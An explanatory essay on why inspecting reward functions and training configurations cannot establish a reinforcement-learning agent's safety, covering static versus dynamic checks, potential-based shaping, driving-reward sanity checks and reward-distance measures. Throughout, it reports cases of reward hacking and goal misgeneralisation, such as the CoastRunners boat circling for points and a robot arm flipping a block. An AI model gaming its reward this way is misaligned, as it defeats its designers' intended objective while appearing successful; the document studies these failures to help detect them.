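# What inspecting reward functions and configurations cannot reveal about a trained agent's safety

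## Rewards, configurations and trained policies

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts itself to increase the total reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) presents the method as a framework for making a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, when their consequences may be delayed. Engineers apply it to robots, communication networks and language models.

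The developers choose the reward and the other settings before training starts, so they can check both for mistakes in advance. This check takes very little effort compared with a training run, but it can find no problems even when the trained agent later misbehaves.

### A warehouse robot and its return

A hypothetical robot carries parcels from shelves to a loading bay. At each time step, its state consists of its location, whether it is holding a parcel, and what is around it. The robot picks an action, such as moving one square north or putting the parcel down. The reward function, which is the formula, program or model that scores the agent's behaviour during training, then returns a number. The developers set this to +10 for the step on which a parcel lands in the bay and −1 for every other step. Delivering a parcel also ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish.

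Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a robot that delivers on its third step gets −1 − 0.9 + 8.1, or 6.2. A detour of two extra steps lowers the return to about 3.1. The short route therefore earns more, although the reward function has no rule about routes. The discount factor has a larger effect than it appears to, since a delivery thirty steps away, nominally worth ten points, adds less than half a point to the return.

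The policy is the function the trained agent uses to choose its actions. It gives the probability of each action in every state, and in current systems it is usually a neural network with many numerical weights. The weights start out random, so the robot wanders. The training algorithm compares the returns that followed different actions and adjusts the weights slightly to make the better actions more likely. After enough episodes, the robot goes almost straight to the bay.

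The developers write the reward function, not the policy. The reward function shapes the policy's weights only through the episodes that took place in training, so the developers could delete it afterwards and the robot would still carry parcels the same way. The intended objective, which is what the designers want whether or not the reward captures it, is one step further removed from the policy than the reward function is.

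Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the reward often comes from a second model that scores the answer or from a set of tests.

### What a configuration contains and what it points to

A configuration is a written list of the settings for a training run or an evaluation. For example, a short configuration in *goodhart* (Sheridan, 2026), a tool that looks for flaws in rewards before training, sets a limit of 500 steps per episode, a discount factor of 0.999, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.001 per step. It also lists the training algorithm, a learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), 256 parallel copies of the environment and a budget of ten million steps.

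A reader can calculate some returns from the reward function and configuration without training an agent. An agent that reaches the goal on the last permitted step gets about 0.61 for the goal after discounting and loses about 0.39 in step penalties, for a return of around 0.21. An agent that runs out of steps without reaching the goal gets −0.39. Even the slowest success therefore scores higher than never reaching the goal.

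The environment, however, appears in the file only as a name, "MiniHack-Navigation". The maps, the rules of movement and whatever might kill the agent are all in a separate program. The warehouse robot's configuration would be similar. It would contain the +10 and the −1, and perhaps the name of a physics simulator, a folder of warehouse layouts, and the path to the weights of a reward model, a network trained on human ratings to score how gently the robot handles parcels. A reviewer reading the configuration would see one line for each of these, but not the simulator's large body of code, the layouts themselves, or the reward model's many weights, which no one can read as a formula.

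*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses "task specification" to mean the reward, any auxiliary rewards, and the choice of training environment together. By that definition, the written reward is one part of the agent's task specification, and often the shortest.

### Static checks, dynamic checks and their errors

A static check inspects the reward function or configuration without training or running the agent. The calculation above is a static check done by hand. A dynamic check runs the environment, the trained agent or the grader (the tests, program or model that determines whether the agent's output counts as success) and observes what happens. Driving the robot through fifty unfamiliar layouts and counting its deliveries would be a dynamic check.

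Both terms come from software engineering, where people have long argued about the limits of each. A dynamic check covers only the situations that somebody ran. *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* (2017), a slide deck from the US standards institute NIST, repeats Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but is hopeless for showing their absence. Static analysis is in general undecidable, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer for every program. *Evaluating Bug Finders* notes that most tools therefore approximate and are sometimes wrong.

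They can be wrong in two ways. A miss, or false negative, is a real flaw that the check passes over. A false alarm is a warning about something harmless. Recall is the share of real flaws that the check finds:

recall = flaws found / (flaws found + flaws missed)

Suppose ten of the forty reward functions in a batch have a real flaw, and a check flags eight functions, six of them correctly. The check misses four flawed functions and raises two false alarms. Its recall is 6/10, and its precision, the share of warnings that are right, is 6/8.

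High recall alone is easy to achieve. A study overview by CAS, the US National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software, gives the example of a crude text-searching tool with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. The tool looked respectable because the test cases held only one or two harmless pieces of code for each flaw. CAS therefore also counted how often a tool flagged the flaw in a test case without raising any false alarms in that case.

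The denominator of recall is harder to establish because it includes all the flaws, even those that no tool found. Evaluators can get around this by planting flaws. Loembe, in *SATE VI Preliminary Results*, describes test programs with bugs inserted by hand, including 75 in Wireshark, a network analyser of about two million lines. But planted bugs may not resemble the ones that programmers make by accident. *Evaluating Bug Finders* calls for test cases with statistical significance, known answers and relevance to real software, and concludes that these cannot all be achieved at once. Even the known answers can be wrong. Black and Walia (2020), in *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, a report on how two analysers performed, found thousands of mistakes in the official list of errors for their own test suite.

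A checker's recall applies only to the collection of flaws it was measured on. If a checker finds 90 per cent of the flaws in a collection of badly written reward functions, that result is useful, but it gives no estimate of the checker's recall for failures that begin outside the reward function.

### Soundness and completeness

A safety check is sound if it never passes an unsafe case, and complete if it never rejects a safe one. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a check that rejects every configuration is sound and one that approves every configuration is complete.

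Useful tools trade soundness against completeness, as a small example from Black and Walia shows. A program reads in a whole number x, tests that x is not zero, and then divides 1776 by x, so the division is safe. Suppose the analyser tracks x as a single range, from a lowest to a highest value. After the test, x can be any whole number except zero, which no single range can express. To be sure of catching every real bug, the analyser keeps the full range, including zero, and warns of a division by zero that cannot happen. The analyser remains sound, but this false warning makes it incomplete. A reward checker that assumed the robot could deliver the same parcel twice would make the same kind of error in a warehouse where delivered parcels leave at once by lorry.

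The literature uses "sound" and "complete" inconsistently. Black and Walia call a tool sound when every finding it makes is correct, and complete when it makes a finding at every relevant place in the code. According to a 2016 talk abstract from SPLASH, a programming conference, a "sound" static analysis usually means one that catches all bugs, while a "sound" dynamic analysis usually means one that warns only of true bugs, which is close to the reverse. A claim that a checker is sound therefore means little unless the reader knows which convention its makers follow.

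Soundness also means little unless it is defined for a specific class of failures. Black and Walia judged their tools separately on buffer overflows, arithmetic faults, and so on. Similarly, a checker could be sound for one question, catching every case in which the written reward makes standing still the best policy, without detecting whether the robot will drive into people.

### Where a failure can start

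In the warehouse example, the designers want the right parcels in the bay, undamaged. This can go wrong in three places.

In a hypothetical example, the developers give the robot a reward of +10 whenever a scanner over the bay registers a parcel, and the episode continues afterwards. The robot learns to carry one parcel in and out under the scanner all day, which earns a high return but leaves the lorry empty. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In both cases the flaw is in the written reward. A careful reader could find the scanner flaw without running the robot, by asking what happens when the same parcel passes the scanner twice.

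Suppose the developers fix the reward so that the robot receives it once for each correct parcel delivered intact to the bay. The environment can still allow something nobody foresaw. For example, the simulator might check for collisions only ten times a second, so a robot at full speed could cross a thin rack between checks and learn to drive through the shelving. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this to incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics, and note that such assumptions are often details the designer never considered. Inspecting the reward function would not reveal such a flaw, because the flaw is in the simulator. The configuration includes the simulator's name and perhaps its time step, which might make an expert suspicious.

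Even if they repair the simulator as well, the robot can still learn the wrong goal. Suppose the bay is on the north wall in every training layout. "Take the parcel to the bay" and "take the parcel to the north wall" then earn identical rewards in every episode, so the reward cannot favor one goal over the other. If the robot learns the second goal and the company installs it in a building with its bay to the south, it will pick up the parcels, steer around the racks, and stack everything against the north wall. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, mention the best-known real case, an agent that learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin that always lay there in training.

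*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the mechanism in general terms. Two settings of a network's weights can both score well on the training data and differ on new data. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (the solutions it tends towards when several fit) and on accidents such as the random starting weights. Neither is in the reward function. A reviewer who opens the folder of layouts and thinks to ask about walls could see that the layouts did not distinguish between the two goals, but not which goal the robot learned.

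Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means obtaining high reward in a way that fails the intended objective. The term covers both the scanner trick and the drive through the racks, since Krakovna and colleagues count the environment as part of the specification. The idea is older than computing. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* includes the example of universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look selective and raise their ratings.

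The robot at the north wall is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though the reward was correct in training. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. A robot that freezes or spins in circles has failed to generalise, but it is not pursuing another goal. The researchers require only that the behaviour fits a goal, and do not claim that the network contains a goal or a desire.

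The reward helps distinguish reward hacking from a wrong goal. A robot that is hacking its reward scores well while it misbehaves. The robot at the north wall would score terribly, getting −1 repeatedly and never +10, if anyone were still computing the reward after installation. Someone reading a log of rewards from the new building would quickly notice the wrong goal, but the scanner trick would show up only as unusually high rewards.

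Behaviour alone is a worse guide. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, uses a small grid with a goal and some pits, and edits the reward for falling into a pit. At +20 the pit is the best destination. Computing the optimal policy directly from the rules of the grid confirmed this, and the learning agent arrived at the same policy in all ten runs. The pit becomes the best destination only above about +7.8, but at +5 the agent still headed there because it had learned poorly. This second case was at first mistaken for reward hacking. A static check of whether the written reward makes the pit the best destination would correctly flag +20 and pass +5, but the agent would end up in the pit in both cases.

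## How static checks work and what they find

Most static checks of a reward function are arithmetic. A reviewer picks a few simple strategies, such as heading for the goal, standing still or ending the episode as fast as possible. The reviewer then calculates the reward each would earn and looks for a bad strategy that earns more than the intended one. A program can do this faster and for more strategies, but somebody has to write a description of the reward for it first, and the results depend on how accurate that description is.

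### Describing a reward to an analyser

The user of *goodhart* lists the sources of reward one at a time. In Sheridan's scheme, each source has a name, a value and a type, such as "terminal" for the reward at a goal or "per step" for a penalty that recurs. Flags record whether the agent has to do anything to get the reward, whether the amount depends on the state, and whether the designer wants the agent to collect it. The user can also enter a probability of discovery, which is 0.05 for the goal in the MiniHack configuration.

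The documentation includes a reward typical of simulated walking robots. At each step, it gives 1 point for staying alive and half a point per unit of velocity, minus a small penalty for large movements. The flag on the survival bonus notes that a motionless robot still receives it. Standing still for a 1,000-step episode therefore earns 1,000 points, ignoring discounting. Walking at a velocity of 1 earns about 1,500 if the robot stays upright the whole time. But if a fall ends the episode and the robot usually falls before about step 667, it does better by not moving. Sheridan calls this kind of flaw an idle exploit and has written a rule for it.

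Even in this example, the description is simpler than the code. The code multiplies −0.001 by the sum of the squared actions, so the penalty varies from step to step, while the description includes only the −0.001. The tool lets a programmer define each constant once and use it in both places, so its value stays the same in both. But a programmer who changed the formula around the constants, for instance by squaring the velocity, would still have to remember to update the description.

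The tool then applies 44 rules. Nineteen concern the reward, thirteen concern training settings such as the learning rate, and four concern the design of the network. The other eight are warnings about failures that static analysis cannot detect. Besides the rules on idling, one reward rule checks whether an agent could die on purpose to replay an easy level, as happened in the video game Road Runner, and others check whether rewards are too rare for an agent to learn from.

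Each finding is either critical or a warning, and by default a reward passes if it has no critical findings. Warnings count against it only if the user turns on strict mode, and the user can switch off any rule by name. Interpreting a colleague's "pass" therefore requires knowing which options they used.

### When ending the episode beats reaching the goal

The first example in the documentation has a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, a penalty of 0.01 per step and a limit of 500 steps. The tool marks it as critical and reports that death beats survival by a factor of 9.6.

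The sums are easy to do by hand. Without discounting, an agent that reaches the goal on step t earns

1 − 0.01t

Reaching the goal earns a total of 0.5 on step 50, 0 on step 100 and −4 on step 500. An agent that never finds the goal earns −5, and one that ends the episode at once, for example by walking into lava, earns roughly 0. After about step 100, reaching the goal is therefore worth less than dying immediately. With a discount factor of 0.99, this threshold falls to about step 69, although the penalty for running out of time also shrinks from 5 points to about 1.

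Reaching the goal is still the best policy for a skilled agent. If it can cross the maze in 40 steps, it earns 0.6, which is more than it can get from the lava. The danger is early in training, while the agent is still bad at the task. Suppose it takes 50 steps when it finds the goal and uses up all 500 when it does not. Its average return is then above zero only if it succeeds in more than ten episodes out of eleven. A beginner succeeds far less often, so the easiest way for it to raise its return is to die sooner, and if it dies on the second step, it gets little practice at finding the goal.

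Cutting the penalty to 0.001, as in the MiniHack configuration, helps a good deal, but the same untrained agent would still need to succeed in about a third of its episodes before trying earned more reward on average than dying. The configuration lists the chance of discovery as 5 per cent. A reward function that works for a trained agent can therefore still lead an untrained one to learn to die rather than try.

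If the maze has no lava, pits or monsters, the agent cannot end the episode early, and the critical finding is a false alarm. A user cannot tell from the three numbers in the command whether the maze has such hazards. The documentation also doesn't show where the 9.6 comes from. Any such ratio must depend on when the agent dies, how often it would have found the goal, and the discount factor. A user can confirm that a weak agent gets more reward by dying early, but should not rely much on the size of the difference.

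*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle. The car receives a small penalty for every moment it makes no progress, and during a long wait these penalties can exceed the penalty for a collision. With hypothetical penalties of 0.1 points per step for waiting and 10 points for a crash that ends the episode, waiting for more than 100 steps is penalized more than driving into the obstacle.

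### The CoastRunners loop

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress around it. OpenAI researchers included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming the score would reflect how well an agent raced. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

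A static check for loops multiplies the points a target is worth by the number of times the boat can hit it before the episode ends, then compares the result with the reward for finishing. In *goodhart*'s built-in version of the game, the loop earns 800 and finishing earns 100, so the tool reports a critical flaw.

Both numbers come from Sheridan's encoding, not from measurements of the game. The real boat scored a fifth higher than human players, who were also collecting targets. The encoding gets the direction of the problem right, which is probably enough for a warning.

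A bigger difficulty is that the multiplication only works if somebody has entered the fact that the targets reappear, which is a fact about the game's program. The researchers in 2016 could have learned this by playing for a few minutes, and a form with the question "does this reward come back?" might have prompted them to think about it. They would also have needed to notice that a boat could circle between three targets faster than it could collect new ones along the course. Sheridan wrote the example about ten years later, knowing what the boat had done, so it shows how the rule works but is weak evidence that the tool would have caught the problem at the time.

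### Shaping rewards and reward cycles

Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind (2020), describe the targets in CoastRunners as an example of reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. They say the circling happened because the extra rewards were not "potential-based". Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) contain a similar example, in which a simulated cyclist is supposed to ride to a distant place and earns extra reward for staying balanced. If turning towards the destination risks a fall, riding in circles can become the best policy.

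The warehouse robot, with its +10 for a delivery and −1 for every other step, shows how such a cycle arises. Suppose the developers add 3 points whenever the robot moves one square closer to the bay, and nothing when it moves away. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the robot gains 1 point each time it steps forward and back, and it can repeat this until the episode ends. Over 500 steps, without discounting, this earns 250 points. Delivering a parcel from ten squares away earns only 31 and ends the episode.

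The obvious fix is to subtract 3 points for each square the robot moves back. The robot then gains nothing from the shaping reward by shuffling back and forth, and loses 2 points in step penalties each cycle.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general method. The designer gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds to the reward for every move the change in potential. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* write the added reward F as

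F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the action a, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. For the repaired robot, Φ is −3 times the distance to the bay, and γ is 1.

When someone adds up F over a whole episode, nearly everything cancels, because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains, for an episode that starts in state s₀ and ends after T steps in state s_T, is

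γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, as it is at the bay, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy gets the same bonus from the same starting point, so the policies that were best before the shaping are still the best. Time limits can break this, because an episode that stops with the robot far from the bay ends at a nonzero potential unless the designer sets the potential to zero at the cut-off.

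The condition is also necessary. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that adding any other kind of bonus may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in shaped rewards to bonuses that violated the condition.

This is a convenient static check because a reviewer can compare the formula of a shaping term with the form above without knowing anything about the environment. However, it produces some false alarms. The robot's original bonus of 3 points per square breaks the rule but does no harm at a discount factor of 0.9, where endless shuffling is worth about 5.8 points and a direct delivery about 17.3. At 0.99, shuffling is worth about 50 points and the delivery about 29, so the flaw is real. A reviewer who checked only the form of the bonus would flag it in both cases. Calculating the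 returns would distinguish the two cases, but only for the strategies the reviewer thought to include.

### Eight questions about driving rewards

The most thorough manual review of published rewards comes from research on self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight sanity checks and applied them to the rewards in 19 papers. They examined ten of the papers in depth, usually after corresponding in detail with the people who wrote them.

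| Check | What the reviewer asks | A failure is |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward steer behaviour instead of measuring outcomes, without a safe method or a good argument? | a flaw |
| Preference order | If people agree that one drive is better than another, does it also score higher? | a flaw |
| Risk tolerance | At what crash rate does driving score the same as staying parked? | a flaw, if people would find that rate unacceptable |
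| Loopholes | Does a trained car behave badly in a way that raises its score? | a flaw |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out an outcome that matters? | a warning |
| Redundant attributes | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | a warning |
| Trial and error | Did the designers tune the reward by watching what agents learned from it? | a warning |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper omit the reward, the end conditions, the discount factor or the length of a time step? | a warning |

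For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared two imaginary trips, one in which a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Presumably everyone prefers the parked car. Nine of the ten reward functions came with enough information to calculate each trip's total reward, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher total.

The two rewards that got this right then failed on risk. Here the reviewers looked for the probability p of a successful trip at which a reward makes no distinction between driving and staying parked:

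p × (score for success) + (1 − p) × (score for a crash) = score for staying parked

A hypothetical reward gives 10 points per kilometre on a ten-kilometre route and subtracts 100 for a crash. Success scores 100, a crash halfway scores −50 and staying parked scores 0, so the reward ranks the three outcomes correctly. But p, the chance of success at which driving and parking have the same average score, is one third. Counting the distance driven before each crash, that is one crash every ten kilometres. In general, the break-even distance is the penalty divided by the points per kilometre, so raising it to 100,000 kilometres here would require a penalty of a million points.

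Even the strictest of the nine published rewards would reward driving more than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the reviewers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, so real-world safety is not a fair test of it.

A designer could reply that a huge penalty would teach a beginner never to leave the car park, which is the lava problem again. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a policy that drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually towards its true value as the car improves. They reject a permanently low penalty because the reward is supposed to describe the task, which does not change with the driver's skill.

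Thirteen of the 19 papers also clearly used shaping, for instance by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of the lane or penalising it for changing lanes. Following these incentives can be a mistake, for example when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably at the kerb. The reviewers studied eight of the thirteen papers closely, and none of those eight stated which part of the reward was shaping and which was the real objective.

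All eight groups who described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. The reviewers suspect that this is why they found no spectacular loopholes, since the designers would have noticed a car driving in circles and patched the reward. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm, training time and roads that the designers used. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, end conditions and time step, so a reader could not have done all the calculations for the other nine from the paper alone.

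Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed driving rewards again three years later and found no other comprehensive method for validating them. They object that some of the eight checks are very hard to carry out. Checking whether a reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour is simple enough when there are two trips to compare, but they consider it impractical to do by hand for everything that can happen in traffic. They propose generating dangerous scenarios automatically and watching how the agent behaves in them, which is a dynamic check. The loophole check, one of the eight, is already partly dynamic because it starts from the behaviour of a trained car.

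The objection seems right, but it does not apply to the crash-or-park comparison. That comparison takes a few minutes, and seven out of nine published rewards failed it.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

These checks all look for particular flaws. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) and STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) instead measure how far a reward is from a better one, without training an agent.

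Rewards that look different can have exactly the same best policies, so subtracting one formula from the other would not work. For example, doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) gives the full set of changes that do this. EPIC and STARC therefore convert each reward to a standard form that removes shaping and differences of scale before comparing them.

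EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions by converting each to a standard form and correlating the results over a chosen set of transitions between states. A perfect positive correlation gives a distance of 0, and a perfect negative one gives 1. STARC is a family of measures that also compares rewards in a standard form, chosen so that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising one reward when the other is the one that matters.

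For the warehouse robot, the distance between the original reward and the version with potential-based shaping is 0. The distance from the original to the version that adds 3 points per square and never subtracts them is positive, so the measure detects the change that caused the shuffle.

Both measures need a correct reference reward to compare against. In this example, the developers have their original reward. Needing a reference is reasonable when developers know the right reward but it is too sparse to learn from, and they want to test a more helpful substitute. The measures would not have caught the scanner trick, because the developers there believed their reward was right. They would have used it as the reference and measured a distance of 0.

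EPIC's results also depend on the choice of moves. If the collection contains hardly any in which a robot carries a parcel back out of the bay, the measured distance between the scanner reward and a correct one will be close to zero. A small distance is also difficult to turn into a guarantee about behaviour. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* says that it is very hard in practice to limit the loss from following the best policy for a reward that is only approximately right.

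### What a machine-checked proof covers

Sheridan links 24 of *goodhart*'s 44 rules to theorems written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. None of the collection's 103 theorems uses Lean's placeholder for unfinished steps. The collection includes the shaping theorem of Ng and colleagues and some results on when one reward can safely substitute for another.

The links between the rules and the theorems vary in strength. For 13 rules, Sheridan describes the Python check as a direct instance of the theorem. For another seven, the theorem covers the central idea, and the code adds discounting and thresholds. For the last four, the theorem only shows why the issue matters, and the code uses a rule of thumb. Lean checks the theorems but not the Python code, so a rule could contain a programming mistake even when its theorem is correct.

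Even a correct program can miss a flaw if the user's description does not match the environment. Suppose a tool relies on a theorem that if a target is worth v points, can be hit n times, and v × n exceeds the reward for finishing, then finishing at once is not the best policy. The theorem holds for all values of v and n. But a user who describes CoastRunners without realising that the targets reappear would enter n as 1. The model would then contain no loop, and the tool would not flag one, even though the boat in the actual game still circles to hit the targets again.

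The proofs rule out one source of error, faulty mathematics in the rules they cover, and they force the author to state each assumption exactly. A user who gets a warning from one of the 13 directly linked rules can be fairly confident that the flaw exists in the reward as described. Only the person who wrote the description can guard against other errors.

### How often the checks find real flaws

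DRLinter, the static checker that comes closest to having a measured detection rate, does not examine rewards. Its developers, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021), read 761 forum questions and bug reports for *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*. They identified 27 faults specific to deep reinforcement learning programs and sorted them into 11 types, including agents that never try anything new and programs that fail to notice when an episode has ended. DRLinter converts a program into a graph, with nodes for parts such as the environment, the exploration method and the network updates, and then searches the graph for missing or incorrect parts. This takes less than two seconds per program.

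DRLinter was tested on 21 faulty programs. Fifteen had planted faults, and the tool found all of them. On the other six, which were real programs from the forum, it had a recall of 75 per cent and a precision of 100 per cent. The paper's abstract gives these figures for all 21 programs, but the results section reports them for only the six real ones. One of the faults it missed was an unsuitable activation function, a setting inside the neural network. DRLinter could not have found it because its graphs leave out the network's internal details.

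The six programs came from the same collection of faults that the team had used to define the 11 types and to decide which faults to plant, so they were not a fresh test. The gap between a perfect score on planted faults and 75 per cent on real ones is consistent with the concern that planted faults are easier to detect, but with only six programs it could be chance.

None of the 11 fault types is a badly designed reward. When the team surveyed 19 developers and researchers about the list, three raised problems with how people define the task, including its reward and evaluation metrics. The team left these problems out because it judged that they were not directly related to faults in programs. DRLinter's recall therefore can't be used to estimate the recall of a reward checker.

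*Reward Failure Dataset* (Sheridan, 2026) is the obvious source for measuring how static checks perform on reward flaws. It contains 213 descriptions of rewards from 134 papers published between 1983 and 2025, on subjects including driving, finance and nuclear fusion. There are 135 documented failures and 78 rewards that worked as intended. Each entry lists the reward sources and their flags, the reason for each flag, what went wrong, and which of *goodhart*'s rules were triggered. Each is also labeled "structural" or "dynamic", which presumably separates failures visible in the written reward from those that appear only when something runs.

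Neither the dataset's documentation nor the tool's gives a detection rate, and nobody else appears to have published one. The rate could be calculated from the dataset's entries, which include 78 sound rewards that can be used to count false alarms, but it would depend heavily on which failures go into the denominator. If 100 of the 135 failures were structural and the tool caught 90 of those and nothing else, its recall would be 90 per cent for structural failures and 67 per cent for all failures. The sample code in the documentation makes it easy to use the wrong denominator, because a line commented "Filter to structural failures" selects every failure, including dynamic ones.

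Even a careful calculation would probably overstate how well the tool works. Sixty-six of the entries are the examples that come with *goodhart*, so the rules and the test cases have the same author. Another 27 come from Krakovna's catalogue of specification gaming, which collects memorable failures that had already happened. As with the boat, whoever encoded these failures could read what had happened before deciding which flags to set. The sources may also vary in quality. According to the documentation, every entry traces to a published paper, yet one of the four permitted labels for the basis of an encoding is "unverified folklore".

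One person made both the tool and the dataset, and the accompanying paper does not seem to have been peer reviewed. Its citation is formatted as a conference paper but names no conference, and its subtitle differs between the tool's documentation and the dataset's. The software is public on the Python package index (version 1.2.1, with Sheridan's account as the only listed owner), so outsiders can read the rules, rerun the proofs and dispute the encodings. But a convincing test of recall would need a set of rewards that other people had encoded before anyone trained an agent on them.

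## Why the reward and configuration do not determine behaviour

Suppose the developers of the warehouse robot train it ten times with the same reward function and configuration. Seven robots learn to take parcels to the loading bay. The other three learn to take them to the north wall, the wrong goal described earlier. A static check of only the reward and configuration has the same input each time, so it gives the same result for all ten robots, and that result is wrong for at least three of them.

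### One result for many runs

Call the reward function R and the configuration C. A static check takes the pair (R, C) and returns either "pass" or "fail". Let p be the share of training runs from that pair that produce an unsafe policy. A pass is then wrong for a share p of the runs, and a fail is wrong for the remaining 1 − p. The check's error cannot be lower than the smaller of the two:

error ≥ min(p, 1 − p)

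For the robots, p is 0.3, so a pass is wrong for 30 per cent of them and a fail for 70 per cent. The pass has the lower error but zero recall, because it misses all three unsafe robots. A fail catches all three but raises seven false alarms. Choosing at random doesn't help, since a check that passed the pair half the time would be wrong for half the robots on average.

A better analyser would face the same limit, because the argument does not depend on how the check works. The three bad robots differ from the seven good ones only because of chance differences in training, which are not in the analyser's input.

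How much the limit matters depends on p. If one run in a thousand goes wrong, the minimum error is 0.1 per cent, which developers might accept for a parcel robot. The formula gives the error of the best possible check, and a real one may do much worse. If every run goes wrong, the minimum is zero, but a check could still pass the pair and be wrong every time, for example if all ten robots exploited the same simulator bug and the check did not account for it.

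A check could instead report the probability that a robot trained this way will be unsafe, but neither the reward nor the configuration contains it. A statement such as "about three in ten robots trained this way will be unsafe" describes the pair, so it could be right for all ten runs at once, and a probability is more useful to a developer than a pass or a fail. The developers could estimate the probability by training several robots and testing each one, but that is a dynamic check, and they would still need to know whether the robot they were about to install was safe.

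### Adding the seed, the code and the weights

An obvious reply is that the configuration left out too much. A computer generates its "random" choices from a starting number, the seed. If C included the seed, the starting weights and all the code for the simulator and the training algorithm, each of the ten robots would have a different configuration, and a check could, in principle, return a different result for each.

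This is correct, and with all of that fixed, the final policy is nearly fixed too. Some variation remains because some routines on graphics chips give slightly different results each time they run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites several studies in which image classifiers and small or fine-tuned language models diverged even though every seed was the same.

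The starting weights matter a good deal for language models, where reinforcement learning begins with a network already trained on trillions of words. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment with two saved versions of OLMo-2, a model with seven billion parameters. The later version had trained on 5 billion more tokens (pieces of text), on top of about 3,900 billion. Both then learned from the same recorded answers with the same randomly assigned rewards, and the later version's accuracy improved more. This design isolates the effect of the starting weights, which a configuration file usually identifies only by the name of a saved model.

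This extra information is hard to use. Nobody can tell from the seeds 41 and 42 which one leads to the north wall. In general, the only known way to find out is to carry out the training updates in order, which means the check has to run the training. For a very small problem, such as the grid with pits, a program can compute the best policy directly, but the agent may not learn that policy.

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, as proof that such a check is impossible. It states that if some computable functions have a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function that program computes has the property. "Outputs a safe policy" looks like a property of this kind, so the theorem rules out a perfect checker for every possible training program.

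The theorem covers programs that may never stop, but a training run of ten million steps does stop. Anyone with the hardware can execute it and obtain the policy. If the policy can meet only a finite number of situations, they can try every one. A computer can therefore answer the question for a real training run, although this may take an absurd amount of computation. The theorem also allows checkers that are sound but incomplete.

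The argument about the ten robots holds even with unlimited computing power. A computer given all the code but not the seed could simulate every possible seed and calculate that p is 0.3, but it could not determine which robot was in the crate.

### How much identical runs differ

The minimum error matters in practice only if identical training runs produce different results. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) provide the classic evidence in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on new examples of the same kind as the training data. Such models can behave very differently on other kinds of examples. If misleading training data fully explained failures in use, two identically trained models should have the same defects.

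The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

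These numbers also show that the seed had a limited effect. All 50 copies were bad at pixelated images, and the fall in accuracy from 76 to 20 per cent was much larger than the differences between copies. If a user needed 50 per cent accuracy, every copy would fail, so p would be 1 and the minimum error would be zero. If the user needed 20 per cent, roughly half would fail and no static check could do much better than a coin toss. Differences between seeds therefore limit a check only when training produces some models that are acceptable and others that are not.

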